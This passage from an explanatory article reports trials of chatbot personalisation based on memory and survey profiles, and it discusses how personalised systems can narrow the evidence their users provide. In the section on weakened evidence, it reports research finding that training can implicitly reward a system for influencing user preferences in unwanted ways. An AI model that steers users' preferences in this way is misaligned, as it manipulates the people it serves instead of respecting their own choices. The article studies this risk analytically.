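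- **Survey.** It received a profile written from a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality, values, hobbies and goals.

People in the last two groups noticed the personalisation, but it had no significant effect on most outcomes, including how close they felt to the chatbot, how useful or competent they found it, how much they regretted sharing information, and how capable they felt. Nor did it lead them to accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Ratings of closeness, usefulness and competence rose in every group over the five days. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure, although the study had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

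They did find some differences from the control group, shown here in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take the advice on day one | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Daily growth in personal disclosures, counted from messages | +0.08 | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking human experts for advice afterwards | No clear difference | +0.29 |
| Agreement that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23 | −0.16 |

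The researchers suggest that people resist advice from a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but this can't explain the memory group's result on day one, when the chatbot had no memories to use. The chatbots in the memory and survey groups had the same extra instructions on how to personalise, which may have made their advice less appealing. The survey group's willingness then rose faster than the control group's, closing about half of the gap by day five.

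People in the memory group gradually revealed more about themselves but did not report more intimate conversations, so they may not have noticed they were sharing more.

The result on human experts is the only effect of personalisation on the preregistered outcomes that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it comes from an analysis that departed from the original plan. Comfort with asking people for advice fell in the control and memory groups but held steady in the survey group. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. They also assigned the topics, which limited how much a profile could help.

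### Neither trial tested reasons separately

Neither trial shows whether knowing why people prefer something helps beyond knowing what they prefer. The individual model in PRISM-X learned from ratings alone. The trial's preference summaries may have included some reasons, but mixed them with demographics, past choices and stated preferences. In the DeepMind trial, the survey profiles combined values and goals with age, income and diet, and the memory summaries kept whatever had come up in conversation.

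### How a personalised model can weaken its own evidence

A system that adapts to a user also changes what that user can choose next. *The Personalization Paradox* (Ontañón and Zhu, 2021) describes a film service that wrongly concludes that someone likes only science fiction. It recommends nothing else, so the person watches more science fiction, which seems to confirm the mistake. Even a correct profile can go out of date if being shown so much science fiction makes the person want documentaries.

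The same can happen with user A. Suppose a system assigns a 70% probability to A preferring formal answers and 30% to A preferring casual ones, and that A picks the preferred style 90% of the time. If A picks a casual answer over a formal one, the probability that A prefers formal answers drops to 21%. But if the system writes only formal answers, A has to choose between two of them, and the choice gives no evidence about whether A prefers formality. The probability should stay at 70%, but a system that mistakenly counts the choice as a vote for formality would raise it to 95%.

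Wang and colleagues found that models with a user profile mention fewer useful options. Users can't easily choose an option that the answer leaves out. The system may also change the user's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training a system as if preferences were fixed can implicitly reward it for influencing them in ways the user may not want.

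The two trials support parts of this account but don't test all of it. PRISM-X shows that training strengthens traits that people then reward, and the DeepMind trial shows that a model with memory can draw out more information about the user, though not necessarily more varied information. Neither trial checked whether using a personalised model made people's later choices narrower or less informative. PRISM-X largely avoided this problem because its training data came from unpersonalised models and participants always saw four different replies. Participants' stated preferences were stable, but this doesn't rule out narrowing, since they had not spent the two years using the personalised model.

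Ontañón and Zhu suggest that a system should collect data in a neutral period before it starts adapting. In an app that encouraged exercise by letting people compare their step counts with other users', they left out competition to avoid pushing people towards particular comparisons. This may have made the app less motivating. A chatbot could instead occasionally show a pair of answers that ignores the profile, though this would sometimes give the user a less suitable answer.
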